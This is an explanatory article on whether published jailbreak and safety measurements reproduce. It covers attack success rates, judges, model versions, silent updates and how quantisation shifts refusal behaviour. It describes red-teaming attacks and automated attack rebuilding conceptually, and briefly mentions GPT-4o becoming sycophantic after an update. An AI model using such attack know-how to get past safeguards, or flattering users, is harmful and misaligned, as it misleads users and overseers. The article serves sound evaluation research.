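# How reproducible published AI safety and jailbreak results are across model checkpoints

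## What a published safety or attack number is made of

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon or a scam email ready to send. The training does not always work. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give, and *red teaming* means deliberately trying such prompts so that developers find weaknesses early. Red teaming began as a search for examples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers increasingly use it for measurement as well. The typical result is a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests on which an attack works or the share that a model refuses.

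A published safety or attack percentage is the result of a procedure with a dozen or more settings, each chosen by someone, rather than a fixed property of the model. Whether the same procedure would produce the same percentage next month, in another laboratory or on the next version of the model depends on which of those settings stay the same.

### One request, start to finish

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test set and archive of attack results, gives a sample record for a request to write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password. The record's fields, each of which involves a choice, are the plain request, its category of harm, the final prompt sent to the model, the response, the number of queries the attack used, and a yes-or-no label for success.

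The request comes from a dataset, and datasets differ in more than size. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the work of an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, use 264, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. To pick them, they sent a pool of public prompts to twelve models and dropped every prompt that drew an unsafe answer from fewer than two. They ranked the rest by how many models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose from the top of the list. That is a sensible way to find requests where an attack has something to break. It also means that a rate measured on them is not the rate for harmful requests in general. (Maple and colleagues call the plain request a "seed prompt", which has nothing to do with the random seeds below.)

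The next part is the attack, if there is one. An attack is a rule or program that turns the plain request into a different prompt with the same aim, for instance by putting it in a role-play or encoding the words. Some attacks do this once, while others use the model's answers to revise the prompt and try again. Researchers may also build an attack against one model and try it on another, which they call a *transfer* attack.

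Before a prompt reaches the model, software adds a *system prompt*, which contains the chatbot operator's standing instructions, and applies a *chat template*, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These markers can differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of downloadable models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B in its guide *Chat templates*. Both descend from the same parent model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A tester who uses the wrong template may therefore get harmless nonsense from a model and record it as a safe response.

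The model then writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the *decoding settings* determine how the software picks one. The best known setting is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens or limit the length of the answer. Above temperature zero the choice is random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a phishing email in another.

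A *sampling seed* is the number that fixes those random draws. If a tester runs a downloaded model twice at temperature 1 with seed 7, on the same machine and software, the two answers should normally match, but changing the seed to 8 may change the answer. Seeds are less reliable on hosted models, which run on the provider's own computers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, says that answers may differ between requests by default, and that OpenAI promises only a best effort to repeat them when a request sets a seed. Sometimes testers cannot choose the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model Anthropic launched in October 2026, can return an error when a request sets the temperature.

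Last, a *judge* labels the response as harmful or not. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) lists the common kinds: a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model with grading instructions, and human annotators. Judges can disagree about the same response because some count any non-refusal as a successful attack, while others count only responses that give real help with the harm. The *harness* is the software that runs the whole sequence, from sending prompts to computing scores.

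### Two rates and a budget

The average of the labels over all requests is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. In notation close to that of Chouldechova and colleagues, let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be the plain requests, $\tau$ the attack, $L$ the model and $\phi$ its configuration (system prompt, template, decoding settings). The response to request $i$ is $R_i = L(\tau(P_i); \phi)$. The judge $J$ gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. Then

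$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

If 30 of 100 requests end in a harmful answer, the ASR is 30%. The judge compares each response with the plain request $P_i$ rather than the disguised version, because the attack succeeds only if the response serves the original aim.

Without an attack, $\tau$ changes nothing, and the same formula gives what Maple and colleagues call the baseline unsafe-response rate. Their "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe responses without the attack minus the share with it, which equals the ASR minus the baseline. A model with an ASR of 30% and a baseline of 25% has a gap of five percentage points, so most of the 30% would have been there without the attack.

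The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. With $D(R_i) = 1$ when the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(R_i).$$

A model's refusal rate and its ASR may not add up to 100%, even when both are measured on the same responses. Maple and colleagues describe answers that open with a refusal but then supply the help anyway, and answers that sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. A high refusal rate is also easy to achieve, since a model that declines everything scores 100%. Chao and colleagues therefore pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and count refusals there too. The share of harmless requests that a model declines is its *over-refusal rate*, which some authors also report as "refusal rate".

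There is one more choice to make before anyone can compute an ASR. Despite the name, Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an ASR gives the share of attack *goals* that succeed, not the share of attacks. When an attack may draw several responses for one request, somebody has to decide how many it gets before the request counts as failed. That number is the *attempt budget*. With a budget of $K$ responses $R_{i,1}, \dots, R_{i,K}$, the formula becomes

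$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le k \le K} J(R_{i,k}; P_i).$$

Suppose an attack draws five responses for each of 100 requests, and 40 of the 500 responses are harmful, spread across 25 different requests. Then 8% of responses are harmful, but the ASR with a budget of five is 25%, because 25 of the 100 requests drew at least one harmful response. Both figures are correct, but further attempts on the same requests can only raise the ASR, so a reader needs to know the budget to interpret it. Actual budgets can be larger. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that turns published attacks into runnable code, describes one attack that gives up on a request after 20 attempts.

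Fang and colleagues also put the general point in a single line:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = f(\text{dataset}, \text{model}, \text{judge}, \text{protocol}).$$

The protocol includes the attack, all its settings, and the budget. The published success rate for the QueryAttack attack was measured on GPT-4 with requests from AdvBench, while the rate for the Past-Tense attack was measured on GPT-4o with requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4 was the judge for both, but the protocol, request set, and model differ, so the higher rate does not show which attack is stronger.

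### Which model, exactly

A published number depends partly on which model was tested, but the model's name may not be enough to identify it, because different models can share a name and one model can have several.

A *checkpoint* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The downloadable Zephyr-7B is a checkpoint, and so is the half-finished state that a developer saves at step 500 of a 1,000-step training run. Names are a poor way to identify models, as Maple and colleagues found. They meant to exclude from testing any model that had helped write their attack prompts, but they included one by mistake because the hosting company served a compressed copy of it under a slightly different name. For the next release, they plan to match models by checkpoint.

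Outsiders usually cannot inspect the weights of a hosted commercial model, so they have to trust what the provider says about them. A *snapshot* is a dated version that the provider says it will keep unchanged, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an *alias*, which points to the newest snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation on, Claude names have no date but still refer to fixed snapshots, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. OpenAI uses aliases too. According to a July 2026 entry in its *Changelog*, the name gpt-5.6 routes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but may change the safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, which occasionally causes small differences in what users observe.

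Many safety experiments also make new checkpoints by training an existing model further. The *fine-tuning recipe* consists of the data, the number of steps, the method, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same parent model, fine-tuned with different recipes. The *training seed* fixes the random choices within a run, such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning the same parent twice on the same 1,000 examples, once with seed 1 and once with seed 2, produces two checkpoints with an identical recipe but different weights. Unlike the training seed, the sampling seed changes the answer without changing the model.

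### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

Suppose a team reports that an attack has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on some checkpoint, and concludes that it works better than an older attack. Asking whether this result holds up could mean three different things.

A published result of 30% can be checked in three ways. *Repeating* the measurement means that the same team runs its own harness again, with the same checkpoint and settings, to see whether it gets 30% again. In a *reproduction*, a second laboratory obtains the checkpoint, the requests, the attack and the judge, and tries to get the same number while keeping as close to the original settings as the paper and the released code allow. A *replication* is less concerned with the 30% than with the claim that the new attack beats the old one, and tests that claim with different models, different requests or freshly written code.

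The answers can differ. A number may repeat exactly but fail to reproduce because the paper left out the system prompt. It may reproduce exactly, with the same flawed judge, even though the claim fails on every other model. Anthropic scheduled claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 for retirement from its own interface on November 30, 2026. Once a provider withdraws a snapshot everywhere, outsiders can no longer reproduce its results and can only test its successors. A different percentage on a successor does not show that the original one was wrong.

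Sources disagree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the original data and code, and replicability to new studies that each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match the wider scientific community, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A paper with a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore passed the test that now earns "Results Reproduced". The opposite usage survives elsewhere. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of definitions, quotes the researcher Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." In metrology, the science of measurement, reproducibility and repeatability are both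 degrees of precision under stated conditions, according to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), so a result can have more or less of each rather than simply passing or failing.

The three definitions above follow those of the National Academies and the current ACM wording, with two exceptions. They distinguish reruns by what changes, regardless of who does them. They also count reruns on other models as replication, though the National Academies would put some of these in a third category, generalizability.

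### What people decide with these numbers

Wan and colleagues note that researchers use red-teaming results to compare attacks, models and defences. A company choosing between two defences, such as a prompt filter and extra training, will look at the attack success rate under each. Benchmark organisations use the rates to rank models. Maple and colleagues turn each model's rate into one of five grades from Excellent to Poor. Every grade except Excellent depends on the ratio of the model's rate to that of one reference model, so the choice of reference affects the grade. They also list deployment decisions, risk management and new governance requirements as uses of a jailbreak benchmark.

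These decisions place different requirements on a number. A ranking can still be correct if the judge is too harsh, as long as it is equally harsh on every model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an accurate rate for the system that users will get, meaning the final checkpoint with its system prompt and filters in place. A rate from an earlier checkpoint helps only as far as it carries over to that system. Someone choosing a defence may find that all the published evidence comes from older models, and even a perfect reproduction of those results would not show whether the defence works on the model they need to protect.

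## What happened when published jailbreak results were rerun

Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry so that benchmarks could keep up with newly published attacks. To check that its software agents rebuild attacks faithfully, they compared the success rates of 30 rebuilt attacks with the published rates. The new rates were 0.26 percentage points higher on average, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

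### Rebuilding 30 attacks

Jailbreak Foundry divides the work among three language models. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper, including its appendices, and writes a detailed specification of the attack. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the specification into a program. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The loop ends when the auditor accepts the program or the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

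For 22 of the attacks, the original researchers had released usable code, which the agents could consult when the paper left details unspecified. For the other eight, the agents had only the paper. They wrote new code for every attack, even when official code was available, but used the original settings, so the exercise falls somewhere between a reproduction and a replication.

Fang and colleagues took one result from each paper, usually the one for the newest GPT model in the main results. They used the same model, requests and attack parameters, and the same judge where feasible. If the new rate was more than 10 points below the published one, another agent (Claude Code) got one chance to find the cause and patch the program. The system kept the patch if the attack then scored at least as high as before.

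### What the average hides

Three of the printed differences do not match the rates printed beside them. QueryAttack rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, which is 1.8 points rather than the printed 1.2. RTS-Attack fell by 4.2 points rather than 2.2, and TrojFill by 9.5 rather than 6.3. The mean difference stays at +0.26 points after these corrections, so it was evidently calculated from the rates and not from the printed differences. The mean absolute difference, which ignores direction, rises from the printed 5.7 points to 5.9.

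Fourteen attacks did better than published, 14 did worse and two matched exactly, so errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Eighteen of the 30 landed within five points of the published rate. Six were between five and ten points off, and six missed by more than ten. Splitting the attacks into groups brings out some patterns:

| Attacks | Number | Higher / lower / equal | Mean difference (points) | Mean absolute difference (points) |
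|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 14 / 14 / 2 | +0.3 | 5.9 |
| Official code available | 22 | 12 / 8 / 2 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Paper only | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| Published ASR above 90% | 15 | 3 / 10 / 2 | −3.2 | 4.3 |
| Published ASR 90% or lower | 15 | 11 / 4 / 0 | +3.7 | 7.5 |

Most attacks with very high published success rates scored lower when rerun, and most of the others scored higher. This is partly because an attack published at 97% can rise by at most three points. It may also be partly because a very high score usually includes some luck, which a second run is unlikely to repeat in full.

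The repair rule also raised the average. Six attacks got the extra pass, which moved them from an average of 16.2 points below the published rates to 7.6 below, according to Fang and colleagues' figures. This adds about 1.7 points to the mean across all 30 attacks, so without repairs the overall mean would have been around −1.5.

Attacks that exceeded their published success rates were not checked the way shortfalls were. Checking shortfalls first makes some sense, because a programming mistake is more likely to break an attack than to improve it. But SATA-MLM, published at 68%, reached 88%, which Fang and colleagues attribute partly to stronger retries in their version. Their version was a better attack than the published one, but as a reproduction it was off by 20 percentage points, the same error as a result of 48%.

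The comparison has other limits. In three cases, Fang and colleagues replaced the original human judges with GPT-4o. The 30 attacks come from only 26 papers, because four papers contributed two variants each, and two variants from the same paper can both miss their published rates (both versions of SATA overshot by more than 16 points). Rerunning only one setting per paper also leaves most of each paper untested. A matching rate on a single model is weak evidence for a paper's claim that its attack beats older ones or works on many models.

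Still, the median difference was 4.2 points. For these papers, a different team with new code could usually get close to the published rate on the same model, which would be unlikely if most of the rates were flukes.

### What the papers left out

To see how much official code matters, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks both from the paper alone and with the code to read. The mean ASR was 66.5% from the text and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported a mean of 77.0%. (The five gains they list average 20.8 points, one more than those means imply.)

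Most of the benefit went to two attacks, GTA, which gained 48.6 points, and SATA-MLM, which gained 34.8. SATA-ELP gained 10.1 points, and EquaCode and ABJ gained about five each. The attacks that gained most depend on many implementation details, which papers tend to leave out when they explain the central idea. The missing details included default values, exact message formatting, retry rules, and the output format the program requires. Together, these omissions could halve an attack's success rate, even though the details don't seem like part of the attack.

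A higher ASR is not necessarily closer to the published one. Subtracting each attack's gain from its rate with the code shows that four of the five were closer to their published rates without it. SATA-ELP, for example, had a published rate of 48% and reached 54.3% from the text alone and 64.4% with the code. The exception was GTA, which had a published rate of 100% but reached only about 51% from the text alone.

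Fang and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the agents by putting a different model, Kimi K2.5, into each of the three roles in turn, and by removing the planner or the auditor. With Kimi as planner, GTA's rate dropped from 100% to 46%. Someone who had run only that version would have wrongly reported that the result failed to reproduce, when the fault was in their reimplementation.

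For ReNeLLM, by contrast, the full system got 72.4%, well above the published rate of 58.9%. All five weakened versions came closer to the published rate, scoring between 54% and 66%. Presumably their mistakes offset whatever had made the full version too strong. A rate close to the published one can therefore come from a worse copy of the attack.

Fang and colleagues compared the original and rebuilt versions of the Past-Tense attack on three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after using all 20 attempts. The researchers also compared four rebuilt attacks with the official code, scoring them on eight criteria such as control flow and parameters. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16.

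Two of those four had missed their published rates by a wide margin. ReNeLLM scored 13 but overshot by 13.5 points, and TrojFill scored 15 but fell 9.5 points short. So code that looks right can still fail to reproduce the published rate. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Fang and colleagues call these checks targeted and "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules", which seems fair.

ISA, an attack from November 2025, had the largest shortfall. Its published success rate on GPT-4.1 was 72%, but the rerun reached only 56%, even with official code and the repair pass. The repair agent found that the core logic already matched. Fang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from details such as the formatting of system messages and the default limit on answer length, and they note that the attack is also sensitive to how a provider serves the model. An auditor comparing a program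 with the description of an attack could easily miss differences in all of these.

### The MLCommons attempt

While preparing the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published attack success rates. They do not say which attacks these were, or how many, because the benchmark keeps its attacks secret.

Maple and colleagues set out to compare current models, and checking old papers was a by-product. Their benchmark covers eight models with downloadable weights, from Google's small Gemma 3N to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They chose models by a fixed rule, ranking the eligible ones hosted on Together AI by one month's Hugging Face downloads and allowing each vendor one model per size class. The rule selected ten models, but Together AI changed its service shortly afterwards and two never completed the test.

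Each of the 264 requests goes to a model as plain text and again in the form of an attack. The twelve attacks come from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and cover eight categories. One is missing from the results because of a problem with the judge. To configure each attack, the team tried a range of its documented settings on about 15 spare requests and three models, and kept the settings with the highest attack success rate (ASR). This favours the attacks, so careless configuration is not an obvious explanation for the failed reproductions.

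The model gets one message and gives one reply. A group of language models then scores the reply on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, the reply counts as unsafe if it gets the top score on either question.

The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The most effective category, role-play and templates, averaged 35.7%. By comparison, the 30 published rates that Fang and colleagues tried to match average 84%.

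Maple and colleagues offer several reasons for the failed reproductions. Some researchers define success more loosely than others, and those who share a definition may still measure it differently. Some of the attacks are several years old, and the models they were first tested on may have been easier to break. An attack tuned against one model may also do poorly on others.

These are all plausible, but the benchmark results cannot separate them, because the models, requests and judge changed together. Maple and colleagues have the same problem when comparing versions of their own benchmark. The Resilience Gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. They warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, since nearly everything about the test had changed.

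Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe replies with an attack than without one. The models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to interpret the replies.

The judge's errors seriously complicate these results. Compared with human labels, it marked 16.4% of harmful replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as harmful. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would score about 38% unsafe, yet the measured average under attack was below 19%. The human-labeled replies must differ from typical replies in the benchmark, and nobody knows how accurate the judge is on typical replies.

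### Same attack, different test

The two efforts are compatible because they measured different things. Fang and colleagues tested whether an attack reaches its published success rate on the original model, mostly by the original standard. Maple and colleagues measured what attacks do to models that people are downloading now. An attack can easily reach its published rate on the original model and still fail on a current one. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models with a single judge, the average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, one of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark.

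An earlier comparison, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found similar contrasts when it ran 17 published attacks on nine models, using its own set of 160 questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. One popular prompt from the internet worked on 99% of the questions with Vicuna, an early open model, and on none of them with Llama 3. Without any attack, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 39% of the same questions, so adding the jailbreak made its answers safer. The 99% result might reproduce on Vicuna, but it would not predict the result on Llama 3. Another attack, LAA, was more consistent, succeeding on at least 55% of the questions with every model.

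Software can change a result even when the model stays the same. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for jailbreak tests, describes errors in existing tools for GCG, an attack that searches for extra tokens to add to a request. GCG changes tokens directly, but real users can only type text, and some token sequences can never arise that way because the software that splits text into tokens would merge neighbouring pieces. Older tools checked the added tokens by themselves, so they missed merges where those tokens meet the rest of the prompt.

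Fixing this and related errors raised the attack success rate by up to 28%, with the same weights, requests and attack. A low published rate may therefore partly reflect a faulty attack rather than a robust model. A smaller problem is that some chat templates insert the current date, so the same code can send a different prompt on a different day.

The difficulty extends beyond jailbreaks. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, rebuilt a published method that uses a language model to detect hateful tweets. The original researchers had identified their model only as GPT-4. Evertz and colleagues tried three dated versions from the GPT-4 family, which caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful tweets. They had simplified the test, so these figures can't be compared directly with the original one. But the versions differed by up to 41 points, so a rerun on a different version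 from the original could wrongly appear to refute the result.

### Missing code and unidentified models

Many published results cannot be rerun with the original code because no public repository can be found. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for official code for 31 safety benchmarks and 382 other papers from November 2022 to November 2024. The topics were jailbreaks, hallucination, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), and most of the 382 papers were about jailbreaks. The researchers found public repositories for 27 of the benchmarks (87%) but only 168 of the other papers (44%).

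Two researchers then tried to run the benchmark code, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Twelve of the 31 benchmarks ran as released, and nine more ran after repairs. The remaining ten had no public code, contained only data or other materials, or never worked. Among the 12 jailbreak benchmarks, four ran as released and four more ran after repairs. These figures are somewhat generous because Chu and colleagues kept the better of the two testers' results. They found no significant improvement in runnability over the period, but a modest improvement would be easy to miss with only 30 dated benchmarks.

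The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine. These can usually be fixed, but testers may fix them differently. Some benchmarks had stopped working after OpenAI changed its Python library. One tester rewrote the affected code for the new library, the other added code to make the old calls work, and both versions ran. Two laboratories could likewise make different repairs and publish results under the same benchmark name without mentioning the changes. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs produced different scores.

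For Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues had usable official code for 22 of 30 attacks, or 73%, well above the 44% that Chu and colleagues found in their audit. The two samples cover different periods, but Fang and colleagues also considered only papers with results on two well-known request sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The papers in their sample were probably easier to rebuild than most.

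Rerunning a published result requires knowing the exact model as well as having working code. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. About half examined the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. In 53 papers (73.6%), the researchers gave too little detail to identify the exact model, omitting, for instance, the snapshot or the degree of compression. Another nine papers had the same problem in part of the work, and none of these 62 papers discussed it.

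## Which model was tested: versions, hosted copies and compressed weights

Even a dated model name may not identify the system that produced a paper's results. Suppose a team measures an attack success rate of 30% on a hosted model. Six months later, a second team sends the same prompts to a model with the same name and gets 12%. The teams may both have measured correctly, because the system behind the name could have changed.

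### From a name to an answer

To reproduce a result, a reader first has to know which weights the model name refers to, and an alias may refer to different weights over time. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has served several successive versions under that name, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose about changes after release.

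Next, the provider's software adds the system prompt and the chat template. Adding one sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to be careful with questions about hacking could turn some harmful answers into refusals, even with the same weights. Testers also change the system prompt. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave every model they attacked the system prompt of Llama 2, which forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content, so that all the models would start from a similar baseline of refusing plain harmful requests. Anyone who reruns their test on the same checkpoints with a different system prompt is testing different systems.

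The provider may also place a filter before or after the model. If the filter blocks a prompt, the harness may record a refusal although the model never received the request. The weights may also be a compressed copy. If the model is downloadable, another company may host it, using its own serving software and compression. Hosting does not always change the results much. When Chao and colleagues ran some models both on their own machines and through the hosting company Together AI, the attack success rates differed by at most three points.

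Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. This includes an unannounced filter, even if the weights stay the same. Fixing the temperature or sampling seed does not protect against silent updates, because these settings only reduce variation within one version.

In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed the update within four days. As Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

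Ristea and Mavroudis give the problem a formal definition. Let $r(i; c)$ be the full configuration (weights, prompts, filters, serving software and so on) that a user reaches through the name $i$ in context $c$, where the context includes the date, the region and the type of account. The name is stable over a set of contexts $C$ if

$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

with the same configuration $s$ each time. A safety claim that relies on an unstable name may be perfectly true of some system, but later readers have no way to recover which one.

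To see how stable model names are in practice, they collected 69,600 readings of the system fingerprint, a field that OpenAI attaches to its responses, for six model names over two months. No name was stable enough by their definition, including dated snapshots. The readings show that a dated name does not fix the whole configuration, but they don't show whether any safety result changed, because a fingerprint can change with new server software that has no effect on refusals.

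Documentation does not fill the gap. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that users can pin to one snapshot, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently reaches. Seven publish quantitative safety results. None gives outsiders a way to trace a response back to the evaluation of the exact system that produced it. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or limit competitive use in ways that may discourage it. (One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence. The survey covers what companies disclose, so it cannot say how often silent updates happen.)

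### A patched model or a wrong result?

The JailbreakBench archive contains an early example of a result that later stopped reproducing. Chao and colleagues used the GCG attack to build prompts against Vicuna, then tried them on dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts worked on 80% of requests with Vicuna, 47% with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. After Chao and colleagues released the prompts, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, which they attribute to likely safety patches. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so the drop was on GPT-3.5, by roughly 42 points.

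These results are from 2024, and neither 47% nor 5% applies to current models. The case is still useful because the 5% figure, taken alone, looks exactly like a failed reproduction. A third team that reran the prompts in late 2024 could have concluded that the original 47% was a mistake.

A sceptic can tell the two explanations apart by grading the archived responses again. If they are harmless, the original judge was wrong and no patch is needed to explain the drop. If they are harmful, the attack did work at the time, and the sceptic can rerun the prompts on Vicuna, whose weights anyone can download. If the prompts still succeed there, they and the harness are intact, and the change must be on OpenAI's side. A fresh run of GCG would show whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness or had only blocked the published strings.

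The patch is still an inference from the drop, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was a filter or new weights served under an old version date. Chao and colleagues responded sensibly by recording the evaluation date for each leaderboard entry and whether the model was hosted or local.

### Compressed copies

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size so that it fits on a laptop or costs less to serve. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. Some audits found that compressed copies refuse less, while others found little change or more refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) set out to explain why these findings differ.

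Kaya compared compressed copies of three small models with the originals, using the same prompts and a fixed date in Llama's chat template, and always picking the most probable token. In one test, the models wrote their own replies from the start to 400 jailbreak prompts. In the other, the harness supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the models continued from there.

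The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14 points. The copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at judging harm. Compressing Qwen2.5-3B increased harmful answers, but only when the test harness had written the start of the reply. In that condition, a judge model found harmful content in 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's answers, up from 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 points, with an interval of 6 to 33. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test. An auditor who tested only Llama would report that compression makes models more cautious, while testing only Qwen2.5 could lead to the opposite conclusion.

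Individual answers vary much more than the overall rate of harmful replies. Even the 8-bit copies, which were nearly identical to the originals on a standard text-prediction measure, worded most of their forced-start replies differently, and the label changed between harmful and not harmful on 3% to 10% of prompts. The overall rates moved by at most 1.2 percentage points because changes in the two directions cancelled out. A few examples of a compressed model answering what the original refused are therefore not evidence that the compressed model is less safe.

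To find the cause, Kaya treated the 4-bit copy as the original weights $W$ plus a rounding error $E$, and built further models of the form

$$W + aE,$$

where $a = 1$ gives the real copy, $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$ halves the error and $a = -1$ reverses it. Compliance changed roughly in proportion to $a$, by −7.2 points per unit for Llama and +4.6 for Qwen2.5. Reversing the error pushed both estimates to the other side of zero, although neither reversal was significant alone. Random errors of the same size moved the models in both directions and averaged out close to nothing. So what matters is the particular pattern of rounding, and each compression program produces its own.

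The label "4-bit Llama-3.2-3B" does not identify which model was tested, because different 4-bit methods can have different effects. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounding, shifted Qwen2.5 about as much as the default program did but did not shift Llama. A popular format from the llama.cpp software shifted neither. A quick quality check may not help, since the Llama version with half the rounding error was almost indistinguishable from the original at predicting text but was already 5.8 points less compliant. Kaya advises comparing each copy directly with its original. The study covers only three small models, and Kaya was the only human labeller, but it is well designed and offers a plausible reason for audits to disagree.

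*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for a somewhat larger model. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of harmful medical requests, compared with 37.3% for the uncompressed model, although it lost very little accuracy on medical exam questions. Refusal rates among the uncompressed models tested ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the compression.

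A host can also save memory by compressing the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results a model keeps for all the text so far as it writes. This leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing model files would not reveal it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates for six models on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, no rate changed by more than 4.4 percentage points. With a 2-bit cache, all six rates fell by between 13 and 59 points.

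The modest changes in refusal rate under 4-bit cache compression hide larger changes in which requests are refused. One model's refusal rate fell from 35.6% to 33.4%, a net loss of seven refusals. But it answered about 23 of the 114 requests it had originally refused, and refused about 16 that it had originally answered. Two laboratories testing this model, one with cache compression and one without, would therefore report similar refusal rates but differ on which requests it refused.

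### Testing which model an API serves

Users who cannot inspect a host's weights can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: given two samples of text, do they come from the same distribution? Their tests use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $k$ score how similar two answers to the same prompt are, let $x$ and $x'$ be answers from the host, and let $y$ and $y'$ be answers from the trusted copy. Then

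$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y).$$

If both samples come from the same model, answers are as similar across the two samples as within them, and the measure is zero. In practice it is never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance could produce. To estimate this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the measure each time. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

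In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. With an average of ten answers per prompt, a simple version of their test caught a typical distortion, such as compression, watermarking or further training, 77.4% of the time.

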